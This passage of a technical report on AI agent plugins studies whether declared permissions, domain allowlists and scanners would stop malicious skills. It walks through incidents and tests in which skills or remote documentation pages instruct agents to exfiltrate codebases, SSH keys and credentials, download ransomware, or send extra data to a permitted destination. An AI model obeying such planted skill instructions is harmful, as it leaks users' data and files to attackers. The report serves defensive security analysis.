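These results are also weak evidence about domain filtering, because the test's manifests did not list domains. An attack that submits data to a new domain would pass if the skill already submits data elsewhere.

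### A harder test for fixed allowlists

*RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) tested attacks that use a destination already on the list. The authors started with 60 pairs of skills, each with a malicious skill and a harmless counterpart. For the network tests, they kept the pairs in which the attack sends data out and an agent had attempted it in at least one of two trial runs. Two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, then ran these skills with two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

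The team modelled one defence on AgentBound's network rules, using a fixed allowlist that covered every destination any task needed. This made it broader than a list for a single plugin. Two of the permitted destinations stood in for the addresses that the malicious instructions named most often. All traffic went to machines the team controlled.

| Defence | Attempted attacks that got through | All runs of malicious skills in which data got out | Harmless runs blocked |
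|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Fixed allowlist | 75.0% | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Check against the current task | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second column is lower than the first because the agents often ignored the malicious instruction or never reached it. The 5.7% in the last column is two runs, which failed because of a limit on the total amount sent, not because a destination was missing from the list.

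The 75% figure appears to rest on only eight attempted attacks, since the published percentages and significance tests fit six out of eight. The team also deliberately put two of the attackers' favourite destinations on the allowlist, so the figure does not estimate how often an ordinary allowlist fails. The result does confirm that the list offers no protection when an attack uses a permitted destination. Whenever an agent tried to send extra data to the same recipient as the user's task, the allowlist let it through.

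The last row of the table is the team's own defence. Before the agent starts, a model writes a "ticket" for the task, which can narrow the host's allowlist but never widen it. Ordinary software, with no model involved, then checks every outgoing transfer against three conditions:

- the recipient is the one the task names;
- the content passes a test for the expected kind of output;
- the total sent so far stays within the task's limit.

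In one test, the task is to send a finished document to an approved address, and the malicious skill adds an instruction to also send information about the user's computer there. When the agent tried to send the computer's details first, over an encrypted connection, the software held the transfer back because it couldn't read the content, then let the document through. In other runs the document went first, and the software refused the second transfer because the task allowed only one.

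This result is promising, but the test was easier than real use would be. The legitimate documents travelled unencrypted, so the software could inspect them. Most real services use HTTPS, so the host would need a decrypting proxy, with the drawbacks described earlier. The researchers also specified a recipient, a format and a limit for each task, whereas a real user might ask an agent to "sort out my invoices" without specifying any of these.

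Gao and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that included SkillGuard, using Claude Code with Kimi K2.6. Malicious skills leaked data in 33.3% of runs without a defence, 22.2% with SkillGuard and 11.1% with the fixed allowlist. These percentages fit three, two and one out of nine runs, so the ranking means little. According to its log, SkillGuard failed because it classified the commands that sent the data as shell execution, which it permitted, without checking where the data was going. As in the original tests, SkillGuard approved anything that would normally require the user's confirmation.

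### Would they have stopped the known incidents?

Li and colleagues review seven incidents, some real attacks and some demonstrations by security researchers. No host enforced a declaration in any of them, so the verdicts below are inferences, not experimental results. The verdicts are based on the assumptions that the manifest lists only what the plugin's advertised job requires and that the host applies it to every process the plugin starts.

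| Incident | Would a file declaration have stopped it? | Would a domain filter have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware skill (December 2025) | Mostly | Yes |
| Unpinned dependency (January 2026) | Partly | Partly |
| ClawHavoc (early 2026) | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Mitiga's testing skill (February 2026) | No | Yes, unless the author declared the destination |
| Claude Code configuration flaws (February 2026) | No | No |
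| Air Security's skill (June 2026) | No | No |
| Zenity's credential thieves (July 2026) | Mostly | Yes |

*From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks. Cherny took an Anthropic skill that makes animated GIFs and added a short function, post_save, that looks like a finishing step for the image. The function downloaded and ran an external script. In a controlled environment, the script encrypted the test machine's files with MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program.

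The user had approved the skill once and saw no further prompts. Claude had reviewed the skill's code, but it could not see the code that the skill downloaded later, according to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025). Anthropic replied to Cato that it warns users before a skill runs and that users are responsible for using only skills they trust.

A GIF maker can work offline, so its manifest would list no domains and the filter would have blocked the download. An attacker could avoid this by including the ransomware in the skill's own folder. A file declaration is more dependable here because the ransomware could still have encrypted only the images that the skill was allowed to change.

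In January 2026, the security company SafeDep showed how a skill's harmless script can turn malicious through an unpinned dependency, a package whose version the script doesn't fix. A Python script can list the packages it needs in its first lines, and a tool called uv installs them when the script runs. After the skill has passed review, the attacker publishes a malicious version of the package, and uv installs it on the next run without any change to the skill's own files.

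The domain filter would have let the package through, because the script needs the public registry to work. Once installed, the malicious code could have read only the declared files and contacted only the declared domains, provided the host also confined the installation itself, since packages can run code at that stage. Declarations would therefore have reduced the damage without preventing the attack. Li and colleagues point to a more direct solution, pinning the version of every package, which takes the skill's author almost no effort.

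In the ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026, attackers uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found 341 that were malicious. Of these, 335 used fake "prerequisites" to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Another company, Antiy, later counted at least 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The stolen data included passwords saved in browsers, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

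Neither a file declaration nor a domain filter applies to a command that a user pastes into their own terminal, because the command runs with the user's full access, outside any sandbox that the host has built for the plugin. SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* reports that the attackers lured users into running commands. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* compares the method to "ClickFix", a fraud in which attackers persuade people to install malware themselves by pretending that it will solve a problem.

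Li and colleagues report that skills in this campaign also directed agents to find credentials and send them out. Declarations and domain filtering would both have applied in those cases. But nearly all the skills Koi identified relied on fake prerequisites, so declarations would probably have missed most of the campaign. Hosts could reduce the problem by installing genuine prerequisites themselves, inside the sandbox, so that users have less reason to follow a skill's installation instructions.

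Researchers at Mitiga Labs published a skill on skills.sh, a large public catalogue, and presented it as a software testing tool. They inflated its download count to make it look popular. Once a developer used it, the skill copied the project's whole codebase to an outside destination. The attack took four interactions with the user and left nothing in the audit log.

A file declaration would not have helped, because a testing tool has good reason to read all of a project's code. Li and colleagues similarly argue that tight sandbox limits do not suit skills that must read and write arbitrary project files. A domain filter would have blocked the transfer if the destination was missing from the manifest. But the author of a testing tool could plausibly declare a domain for "test reports", and few users would object.

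Even then, the declaration could have made the theft easier to notice. Li and colleagues argue that it was hard to detect because nobody had a description of the skill's normal behaviour to compare it with. If a manifest describes a tool as sending short test reports, a large upload to the same domain looks suspicious, provided someone monitors the traffic.

In February 2026, Check Point disclosed two vulnerabilities in Claude Code, both since fixed. In one, a malicious code repository could include settings that made Claude Code run shell commands at start-up, before the user had agreed to trust the repository. In the other, the repository's settings could send all of Claude Code's communication with its model, including the user's authentication tokens, to a server the attacker chose.

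Plugin declarations would not have stopped either attack, because the host itself ran the commands and made the connections. They could help if a plugin tried to write such settings into a project, because the deny_write field in OWASP's format, which protects files that influence later sessions, could also cover configuration files. A domain filter would not stop the write, since changing a local file requires no connection.

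**Air Security's skill.** *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test skill made by AIR, a company that Li and colleagues call Air Security. The skill contained nothing malicious, but it told the agent to consult a documentation page that the company controlled. The company changed that page after security scanners, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, had marked the skill safe. It promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement and says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The instructions on the changed page were deliberately harmless and collected only email addresses.

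A domain filter would have allowed all of this. The skill openly depended on the documentation page, so an accurate manifest would have listed that page's domain. The agent could then have sent the addresses to that domain. File limits wouldn't have stopped the demonstration either if, as seems likely, the agent already knew the user's email address. They would have mattered if the attack had targeted something more valuable, such as an SSH key.

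The same company examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 refer to at least one outside source of instructions that could change without warning. An author can avoid this by putting the documentation in the skill's folder, where a reviewer can read it and the host can detect changes.

In July 2026, attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh under similar names. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, they added malicious code only after many people had installed the copies. The skills then collected SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, and environment files, which often hold a project's keys and passwords, and sent them to the attackers. Zenity Labs, which discovered the campaign, counted more than 1.7 million installations of one family of skills, but this includes repeated installations, so the number of victims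 is unknown.

Declarations would have worked well here, as long as the host kept enforcing the list the user had approved for the harmless version. Most of the stolen credentials were in files that an ordinary skill has no reason to read. The most likely exception is a project's environment file, which a skill with broad access to the project's folder could open. Whichever files the skill could read, the domain filter would have blocked the transfer to the attackers.

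In such a campaign, enforcement on the user's machine would also keep restricting the skills after the platforms had removed them. According to Li and colleagues, the platforms removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Copies stayed on the machines of everyone who had installed them, and a marketplace cannot recall those copies.

### What an approved domain still lets through

A domain filter checks the domain data is sent to, not what the data contains. This matters most for services where anyone can open an account, such as file storage, code hosting and messaging. Suppose a plugin backs up the user's reports to an online storage service. The filter would also let the plugin send them to an attacker's account on that service, because both accounts use the same domain.

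Long allowlists make this more likely. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under security restrictions, uses the same list of 205 domains for every task, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. This is convenient for general programming, where an agent may need any of several package registries, but each additional domain might accept data from anyone. If a host applied the same list to the invoice plugin, the plugin could reach about 200 domains it doesn't need.

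Wildcards have a similar effect. In *Permission Denied*, an entry that begins with an asterisk covers subdomains at any depth. Many hosting companies give each customer a subdomain, so a wildcard for the company's whole domain admits all its customers, including any attacker who signs up. A manifest should therefore name exact hosts wherever it can. If a service uses changing subdomains, the wildcard should cover only the part of the domain that belongs to that service.

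Rules for paths and HTTP methods can narrow access within a single domain. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that does this for the sandboxes where AI agents carry out tasks. Its rules can specify the host, path and method, and it blocks any request they don't allow. Because it checks each request inside the encrypted connection, it can let agents download models but block access to datasets.

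When the proxy in *Avalon-M1* refuses a request, it immediately gives the reason, so the program doesn't wait for a timeout. The proxy can also apply one set of rules during software installation and another while the agent works. Before the new rules take effect, it closes every connection opened under the old ones, so the agent can't keep using a connection left over from installation.

The storage plugin's manifest could permit uploads only to the path of the user's own folder. This works if the service puts the account or folder in the path. If the service identifies the account only by the credential in the request, a path rule cannot distinguish uploads to the user's account from uploads to an attacker's.

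In that case the host has to control the credential. A field like send_only_to, which the invoice manifest uses, ensures that the user's key goes only to the intended service, but it does not stop a plugin from contacting that service with somebody else's key. The proxy would also have to reject requests to that domain unless they carry the user's own credential, which the proxy itself can insert. Uploads would then go to the user's account. The user would still need to stop the plugin from sharing the files from there, for example by giving it a credential that permits uploads but not changes to sharing settings.

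These measures limit where stolen data can go, but they do not check whether a particular transfer is appropriate. A plugin allowed to email the user's customers can still email them the wrong file. For such cases, the host needs something closer to the per-task check that Gao and colleagues tested, or a confirmation prompt that shows the user the recipient and the content.

A malicious author can also declare a domain they control. The manifest is then accurate, the host enforces it correctly, and the stolen data goes to the attacker through an approved connection. Narrow paths and bound credentials do not help, because the attacker runs the service at the other end. File limits still restrict what the plugin can steal, and an operator can refuse domains outside its own allowlist. Without an allowlist, the defence depends on someone noticing that the domain does not fit the plugin's purpose.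 That is easy with a GIF maker that asks for network access, but much harder with a testing tool that asks to send reports to a domain with a plausible name.

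## What does it cost authors to state what was implicit?

Li and colleagues say the main drawback of mandatory declarations is the extra work for authors, but they don't estimate how much. They also say the change would not break existing skills whose declared scope already matches what they do. Both points depend on how much an ordinary plugin has to declare.

### How much there is to declare

Three teams have counted what plugins use, and their results are far apart.

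| Kind of access | 296 MCP servers (Bühler and colleagues) | 1,260 skills (Pan and colleagues) | 6,309 skills (Pandey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the network | 83% | 10–18% | 31% |
| Read files | 74% | 24%, without source code | 35% |
| Write files | 49% | 15%, without source code | 31% |
| Read environment variables or credentials | 80% (variables) | About 4% for each | 13% (credentials) |
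| None of the kinds of access measured | Not reported | 38% | 30% |

The percentages in the third column are calculated from Pan and colleagues' published counts, assuming they counted each kind of access once per skill. The network figure is a range because they counted web pages and online services separately, and some skills may use both.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of plugin. A popular MCP server typically connects an agent to an outside service, so it needs that service's address and often a key. Many skills only give advice. Pandey and colleagues gave almost half of their skills an exposure score of zero, describing them as prose guidance, reference material and style guides. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) studied about 29,000 software-engineering skills and found a scripts folder in only 14% of those from a public registry and 8%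 of those in developers' own projects.

The two studies of skills also counted different things. Pan and colleagues counted only explicit instructions, so "add up the invoices" might not count, even though the agent would have to open the files to follow it. Pandey and colleagues counted anything that a skill's files, including its scripts, made possible. The first method misses access that a skill needs but doesn't mention, while the second can include access that the skill would rarely or never use.

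Even the wording of the capabilities affects what manifests declare. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for the same 296 servers twice, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's. With Android's, the share that declared reading files fell from 74% to 50%, while the share that declared network access rose from 83% to 91%. The differences came from how the model matched the servers' behaviour to each list, plus some random variation between runs.

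The first row of the table matters most for a domain filter. Most MCP servers need a list of domains, but roughly 70% to 90% of skills do not. Li and colleagues expected filtering to add no burden for skills that don't use the network, and that would cover most skills, provided that authors can leave the list out to mean "no network" instead of writing an empty one.

Their reassurance about existing skills covers fewer cases. Of the 770 skills that already list tools, only 166 have a list that matches what they can do. If a host began enforcing declarations now and treated missing ones as empty, the 70% of skills with at least one consequential capability could fail in some way. Their authors would all have to write declarations, or hosts would have to exempt old skills for a time.

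### What it costs to write one

Bühler and colleagues give the only direct measurement of how long it takes to write a manifest. Two of them, a doctoral student with over 15 years of industry experience and a senior researcher, each wrote manifests for 24 MCP servers. Each spent eight hours, an average of 20 minutes per manifest.

An author who knows the code should be faster than the researchers, who had to read each server's code and documentation first. But the researchers only chose from a short list of generic capabilities, while an author must list exact domains, file patterns and variable names, as in the invoice plugin's manifest, and give a reason for each entry. Twenty minutes is therefore a reasonable guess for a simple plugin, but it could be far too low for one that uses several services.

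Pandey and colleagues cite a count of 238,180 unique skills in March 2026. At about 20 minutes each, writing manifests for all of them would take about 79,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person, but that is not much when spread over so many authors.

The number of entries also affects the time. Pan and colleagues report 171 permission entries in their manifests, an average of 7.4 per skill, but they also report using 50 skills, which would make the average only 3.4. Their benchmark, introduced in *Skill-Inject* (2026), has only 23 unique skills, each of which can appear in several tests. The "50 skills" are probably test cases built from those 23, since 171 divided by 23 is 7.4.

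An average of 7.4 entries is high compared with Pan and colleagues' marketplace sample, where the 784 skills that mentioned any resource needed about two permissions each. The benchmark's skills carry out long tasks, such as unpacking, editing and repacking a Word document, so they are probably at the demanding end of the range.

A model can write the first draft. Bühler and colleagues' generator works in two stages:

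1. GPT-5 mini reads the server's code and documentation and drafts a manifest, with a reason for each capability. It does this five times, because the drafts vary.
2. GPT-5 compares the five drafts with the code and merges them into one manifest.

The software rejects any capability that isn't in the vocabulary and any draft that leaves out a reason. The first drafts tended to include unneeded capabilities, such as screen capture or running commands, and the second stage removed many of them.

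Generating the 592 manifests in both sets cost $99.25, or about 17 cents each. At that price, manifests for all 238,180 skills would cost about $40,000. An author can therefore afford to generate a new draft for every release.

### How accurate the generated manifests are

The summary of Bühler and colleagues' paper gives an accuracy of 80.9%. This figure comes from asking the maintainers of 96 popular servers to review the manifests generated for them. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

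| Outcome | Manifests |
|---|---|
| No reply | 71 |
| Accepted as correct and complete | 17 |
| Rejected as inaccurate | 4 |
| Still under discussion | 4 |

The headline figure of 81% appears to rest on only 21 replies, since it matches 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions. With so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%. Maintainers who answered an unsolicited, automatically written request may also differ from those who did not. Acceptances were often brief, such as "It's accurate, thanks", and it is unclear how carefully each maintainer checked.

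The generated manifests agreed with the two researchers' own manifests on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries (48 servers with 17 capabilities each), or 96.4%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most entries are "no". In the full set of generated manifests, the four common capabilities add up to about three per server, so a program that produced only empty manifests would score roughly 80%.

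The generator matched the human version exactly for 28 of the 48 servers, which is the more useful figure for an author. Of the other 20, fourteen had one difference, four had two, one had three and one had four. If a host had enforced the generated manifests without review, up to 20 servers would have had too little or too much access.

Declaring too few capabilities is worse for a plugin's author than declaring too many. In 23 of the 29 errors, the generator left out a capability that the researchers had listed. The other six errors were additions, which can account for at most six of the 20 servers, so at least 14 servers had a capability missing from their manifests. On a host that enforced the manifest, each of those plugins would stop working whenever it needed the missing capability.

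The split between omissions and additions is less certain than the total, though. Bühler and colleagues also report a recall of 0.96, meaning the generator found 96% of the capabilities in the human manifests. If the 23 it missed were the other 4%, the 48 servers would have had about 575 capabilities, or 12 each, which is hard to believe when only four capabilities are common.

The two evaluations also disagree about omissions. None of the maintainers who replied reported a missing capability, yet the researchers found 23 omissions in half of the same group of servers. These maintainers may have overlooked some omissions, or their servers' manifests may have been complete. The researchers may also have listed capabilities that the servers don't need, since one person wrote each human manifest and nobody checked it against a second.

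More important for domain filtering, neither evaluation covered domains. Bühler and colleagues sent maintainers only the generic capabilities, without specific addresses, and compared only those capabilities with the human manifests. A generated manifest that declared outgoing network access could count as fully correct even if nobody had identified the right domain. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but finding every domain is harder than the task in this test.

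### What the minutes leave out

#### Authors who do not program

More than a quarter of the skills that Gao, Baltes and colleagues collected were not about software engineering. The author of a skill for drafting press releases may not know what a subdomain or an environment variable is. Asking that author to list endpoints brings back part of the barrier that Li and colleagues blame for the low adoption of ChatGPT Plugins.

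Authors make mistakes even in the existing header, which has few rules. One rule is that a skill's name must match its folder's name. Gao, Baltes and colleagues found that 9% of the skills in developers' own projects and 2% of those in the registry break it. These mistakes are mostly harmless today because many hosts load the skill anyway. A strict manifest would have many more fields to get wrong, and a mistake could stop the skill from loading.

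A skill without scripts poses a further problem because its author has no code to check. If the instructions say "look up today's exchange rate", the agent chooses the website, and another agent may choose a different one. Even careful readers disagree about what such text requires. When two members of Pan and colleagues' team marked the resources in 1,260 skills, their agreement score was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

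#### Forgotten steps and unknown dependencies

Even authors who program can overlook what their code does. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* describes a skill that fetches a web page and summarises it. The manifest declares access to the website and permission to read a cache folder. The script also has to write the page to that folder before reading it back, but the author didn't declare write permission. A code scanner found the omission, and the author could fix it by adding one line to the manifest.

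Dependencies are harder to account for because someone else wrote them. Suppose the invoice plugin uses a library to read PDFs, and the library downloads missing fonts from its developer's website. The plugin's author may learn of this only when a user opens an invoice with an unusual font and the host blocks the download.

A dependency can also change after the author has tested it. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that declare a dependency, 99% have at least one without a fixed version. A new release of such a dependency could contact an undeclared domain, and the plugin would fail although its author had changed nothing. Fixing the version prevents this, but the author then has to install security updates by hand.

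*Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reduce this work for JavaScript packages. Each package declares which of four broad permissions it needs, and it must hold at least the permissions of every package it depends on. An author can then work out which permissions their dependencies need by checking only the packages they import directly. The method depends on those packages having declarations, so the first plugin authors to write manifests would get little help from it.

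#### Destinations that the user chooses

Authors cannot list domains in advance when those domains depend on the user's request. Pan and colleagues' counts give a rough idea of how common this is. They found 124 uses of a particular kind of online service and 101 uses of web pages. A service usually has a fixed address, but a web page could be anywhere. If all 101 web page uses had unpredictable addresses, the problem would affect about 8% of the 1,260 skills. The true share is uncertain because some pages have fixed addresses and the annotators ignored needs that the text did not state.

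For these plugins, writing the manifest is a smaller burden than redesigning the plugin. An author who doesn't want to declare every domain may have to change it so that the host does the downloading.

#### Upkeep

A manifest has to change whenever the plugin's needs do. Gao, Baltes and colleagues followed 16,244 skills in developers' projects until May 2026, about seven months after the format was introduced. They found that 59% had changed at least once since their authors added them. Most of these changes would not affect a manifest. Among 256 revised skills that the team read closely, 10% had changes to their setup or permissions, and 24% had changes to match a renamed or replaced tool.

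Developers had revised the instructions of 43% of the skills they had written themselves. If only changes to setup and permissions required a new manifest, roughly 4 in every 100 skills would have needed one in that period, and the number could reach 15 if every renamed or replaced tool required one too. Either number is manageable, though a manifest with exact domains and paths would need more corrections than one with broad categories. Ferreira and colleagues describe permission changes in JavaScript packages as rare, but their system has only four permissions, and switching from one web service to another would not change any of them.

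Developers often copy a skill into their own project and never synchronise it with the original, which makes a manifest harder to maintain. Of the 1,295 unedited copies, 40% had missed at least one later change to the original. If an author added a forgotten domain to the manifest, many users would keep the broken version. About a quarter of the copies differed from the original from the start, and whoever changed them would also become responsible for the manifest.

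#### Support

When a host blocks a connection that a plugin needs, the user may see only that some data, such as exchange rates, is missing. They will probably report a bug to the plugin's author. The author may be unable to reproduce it, because their own host doesn't enforce manifests, reads wildcards differently or receives a different address for the same domain.

The user may also wait a long time for a correction. Bühler and colleagues got no reply to 74% of their requests, even though they chose some of the most popular MCP servers. A maintainer might respond sooner to a real fault than to an unsolicited manifest, but nobody maintains many of the small plugins. A host can help by showing exactly which domain it blocked and which manifest entry was missing, so that the author receives a useful report.

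### Why authors would declare too much

The support burden gives authors a reason to declare more than they need. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the plugin will need a certain domain. If the author leaves it out and the plugin needs it, the author loses *M* minutes to complaints and a new release. If the author includes it and the plugin never needs it, the author loses *S* minutes, perhaps because a reviewer asks about it. Declaring the domain saves the author time on average whenever

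> p × M > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently p > S / (S + M).

If a missing domain takes a plugin author 30 minutes to deal with and an unnecessary one takes one minute, an author who wants to save time should declare any domain with more than about a 3% chance of being needed. If nobody ever questions unnecessary entries, they take the author no time, and the same reasoning favors declaring every conceivable domain. Users bear most of the risk of an unnecessary domain, because it gives a compromised plugin another place to send their data.

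Developers on earlier platforms also asked for more permissions than they needed, according to Pandey and colleagues' review of studies on Android, browser extensions and Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. The Android study, from 2011, used a tool called Stowaway to compare the permissions that apps requested with those they used. Later studies made similar comparisons for browser extensions, in 2014, and for 199,295 Alexa skills, in a paper published in 2023.

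Agent Skills currently declare too little more often than too much, the reverse of Android apps. Of their tool lists, 59% leave something out and 39% include something the skill doesn't appear to need, most often file reading. Some lists do both. Pandey and colleagues attribute the reversal to enforcement, since an Android app could not use a permission it had not requested.

If hosts began to enforce declarations, leaving out network access would break any skill that uses it, and authors would have the same incentive as Android developers. The 59% would probably fall quickly and the 39% would probably rise. These figures therefore don't show that skill authors are unusually modest in what they ask for.

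There are some reasons to expect fewer unnecessary permission requests from plugins than from phone apps. Ferreira and colleagues point out that many Android apps requested permissions only to target advertising, which they expected to matter less for software packages. They also expected the developers who install packages to notice when, for example, a text formatter asked for network access. The first reason probably applies to most agent plugins. The second applies less well because many people who install skills are not developers. Whether users read such requests at all is a separate problem.

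The manifest's format also affects how precise authors are. An author who can declare network access with a single word has no reason to be precise, but one who must name each domain does more work for every extra entry. A bare wildcard avoids that work, so a host that wants precise manifests has to reject bare wildcards or discourage them, for instance by sending plugins that use them to a human reviewer.

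### Leaving the work to machines

Authors don't have to write manifests by hand. A model can draft one from the code for a few cents. Alternatively, a host can use a "record, then restrict" mode, in which it runs the plugin without limits for a while, logs every file and domain the plugin uses, and turns the log into a manifest.

A large advantage of recording is that it finds connections made by dependencies without anyone having to read their code. It would have caught the PDF library's font download if someone had opened an invoice that triggered the download during the recording.

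That condition is the main weakness. Pandey and colleagues inferred from skill files that about 1,960 skills could send data over the network. When the team ran nearly all the skills in the study once, it recorded outbound requests for only 286 and saw network programs running for 632. Even if these two groups did not overlap and all of their skills were among the 1,960, manifests based on that single run would have missed the network access of more than half of the 1,960. The sandbox also restricted outside connections, which may have cut some runs short, so an unrestricted recording might do better. The team also found setup scripts that no run would reach, because the skill's instructions never mention them.

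More runs reveal more of the servers a plugin contacts, but rarely used ones can take many runs to appear. If a plugin contacts a backup server in one session out of 20, the chance of missing it in *n* independent sessions is 0.95ⁿ, so it takes 59 sessions to bring that chance below 5%. An author with good automated tests can make the plugin contact the backup server deliberately, but most people who write a skill in plain language have no such tests.

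Recording also captures unwanted behavior. If a dependency is already malicious, or if hidden text in a test document makes the agent contact an attacker, the attacker's domain ends up in the manifest. The author should therefore record with harmless test data, and somebody still has to read the resulting list. The risk is greater when a host records on the user's own machine, because the plugin has full access to real files until the recording ends.

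Reading the code and recording a run miss different domains, so an author can use both. For example, a model reading the source can find a backup server's address that no test reaches, and a recording can capture a font download that the model missed inside a library. Combining the two lists would leave fewer omissions but more unnecessary entries, including domains left over from old versions.

This would probably reduce the initial work on a typical MCP server from 20 minutes to a few minutes. It would also make updates quick, because the tools can run again before each release and list only what has changed. It would help less with skills written entirely in prose, because there is no code to read and different agents may follow the same instructions differently. It would not help with destinations that the user chooses.

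The author would still have to resolve the differences between the lists. A domain that appears in the code but not in the recording could be a backup server, a leftover or an attacker's addition, and an author who had a model write the skill may not know which.

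## Who checks that a declaration is true, and what happens when the plugin changes?

The invoice plugin's published manifest can be wrong in three ways. It may omit something the plugin does, such as the font download hidden in its PDF library. It may include something the plugin doesn't need, such as a second domain the author added to avoid complaints. Or it may be right for version 1.0.0 when the user's machine is already running version 1.1.0. Each error needs its own check, and the host can do only part of the checking.

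### What enforcement catches by itself

*SkillProbe* (2026), a system for auditing marketplace skills, compares the capabilities in a skill's documentation with those in its code and sorts the result into four classes. The table applies these classes to the invoice plugin on a host that enforces manifests.

| Class | Example | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The plugin declares api.rates.example and contacts nothing else | Allows every connection |
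| Under-declaration | The PDF library also contacts fonts.example | Blocks the font download |
| Over-declaration | The manifest also lists files.rates.example, which the plugin never contacts | Leaves the extra domain open |
| Mixed | Both errors at once | Blocks the font download and leaves the extra domain open |

The host refuses connections to domains missing from the manifest, so under-declaration fails even if no one checks for it. A dishonest author therefore gains nothing by leaving out the attacker's domain. Authors who omit a domain by mistake still want to find the omission before users do.

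Enforcement doesn't prevent over-declaration. If a plugin declares a domain it doesn't need, the plugin still works, nobody complains, and the domain stays open for as long as the plugin is installed. Plugin authors have good reasons to request too much access, so someone has to compare the manifest with the plugin's purpose.

Software can do some of this comparison. The scanner for the skill registry Tank checks each manifest against the code at publication. It rates undeclared network access as critical, undeclared file writes and subprocesses as high, overly broad patterns as medium and unused permissions as low. On a host that enforces the manifest, the remaining risks rank in almost the opposite order, because the host would block an undeclared connection, while an unused permission stays available to anyone who takes over the plugin. Tank's ranking makes more sense for spotting suspicious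 authors, or for hosts that don't enforce anything.

A dishonest author can also avoid the "unused" label by having the plugin send a small usage report to the extra domain. The scanner can detect that the plugin contacts the domain, but it cannot determine whether adding up invoices requires it.

Checkers also have to decide what a missing manifest means. *Scan Before You Install* (2026), which describes another scanner for skills, treats a missing or unreadable declaration as unknown and an explicitly empty one as a claim that the skill needs no permissions, so only the empty one can be false. A host that enforces declarations can't leave the question open, because it has to either allow or refuse the connection.

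### Reading the code

Static analysis checks a manifest without running the plugin. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, extracts a skill's commands, environment variables, web addresses and code blocks. It then infers which capabilities these need and reports any that exceed the declared ones. If the invoice plugin's script read RATES_API_KEY but the manifest had no entry for environment variables, the tool should report the undeclared access.

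Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. The malicious ones imitated 13 types of attack, including credential theft, hidden commands and cryptocurrency mining. The tool caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills (93%) and raised no false alarms on the 270 benign ones. It caught 97% of the malicious skills in each of the two SKILL.md formats, but only 84% of the malicious MCP server configurations, which often consist of little more than a command and its arguments.

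Twelve of the 20 misses involved a deceptive name, either a skill named to resemble a popular one or a public package with the same name as a company's private one. Recognising these takes a list of legitimate names, which the skill's own files don't contain.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bhardwaj generated the benign skills to contain no malicious behaviour. He acknowledges that real skills, which often run interpreters and use the network for good reasons, would be a harder test. Simple pattern matching alone found all 250 detected skills. A more elaborate analysis, which looked for data moving from a private source to an untrusted destination, found no others.

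The test measured whether the tool could separate malicious skills from benign ones. A skill counted as caught if the tool reported any problem of at least medium severity. Nobody checked how often the inferred capabilities were correct, so the 93% does not measure how many incorrect manifests the tool would find. It also does not measure how well the tool finds undeclared domains, because Bhardwaj's capabilities don't name domains.

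The method's main advantages are speed and consistency. Scanning all 540 skills took about 0.3 seconds, so a marketplace could repeat the check for every release, and a fixed set of rules gives the same answer each time. A language model can understand more of what a skill does, but its answers vary. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills with their model-based scanner, 84% received the same verdict on whether they were malicious. If a marketplace used such a scanner to reject manifests, some authors could pass by resubmitting the same files.

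### Running the plugin

A test run gives more concrete evidence. The checker runs the plugin in a sandbox, records every connection and file access, and compares the record with the manifest. If the plugin contacts fonts.example, which the manifest doesn't list, the record shows the exact domain and the time of the request. Plugin authors can do a test run before publication. Tank has a command that runs a skill with only its declared permissions, so an omission causes an error on the author's machine instead of a user's.

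A run covers only the parts of the plugin that it reaches, and manifests that a host records automatically have the same limit. A malicious plugin can also do nothing harmful until a particular date, or whenever it detects signs of a sandbox.

Pandey and colleagues looked for signs of risk in skills by reading them and by running them, and the two methods often flagged different skills. Of the 3,339 skills flagged by at least one method, both flagged 978, reading alone flagged 1,653 and running alone flagged 708. Reading identified unvetted third-party components in 703 skills, while running identified them in only one. Running more often showed an effect spreading beyond the component that caused it. These were general risk findings, not errors in manifests, but a marketplace that used only one method would presumably miss many manifest errors too.

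Neither method can prove that an entry is unnecessary, since test runs can miss a backup server that the plugin seldom contacts. A reviewer who deleted every entry that went unused in testing would often break a plugin that had declared its needs correctly. The reviewer has to read the reason given in the manifest, look for the address in the code and, if neither explains the entry, ask the plugin's author.

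### Why instructions resist both methods

These checks work best on code. If a skill only tells the agent to look up today's exchange rate, the choice of website depends on the model, the user's request, the tools available and whatever else is in the conversation.

A static analyser cannot find a domain in such an instruction. Bhardwaj treats behaviour that arises only from a model's reasoning as outside the scope of static analysis. A test run would record a domain, but only the one that a particular model chose for a particular request. Testing two models on ten requests each takes 20 runs, and the results may no longer hold when the host switches to a newer model.

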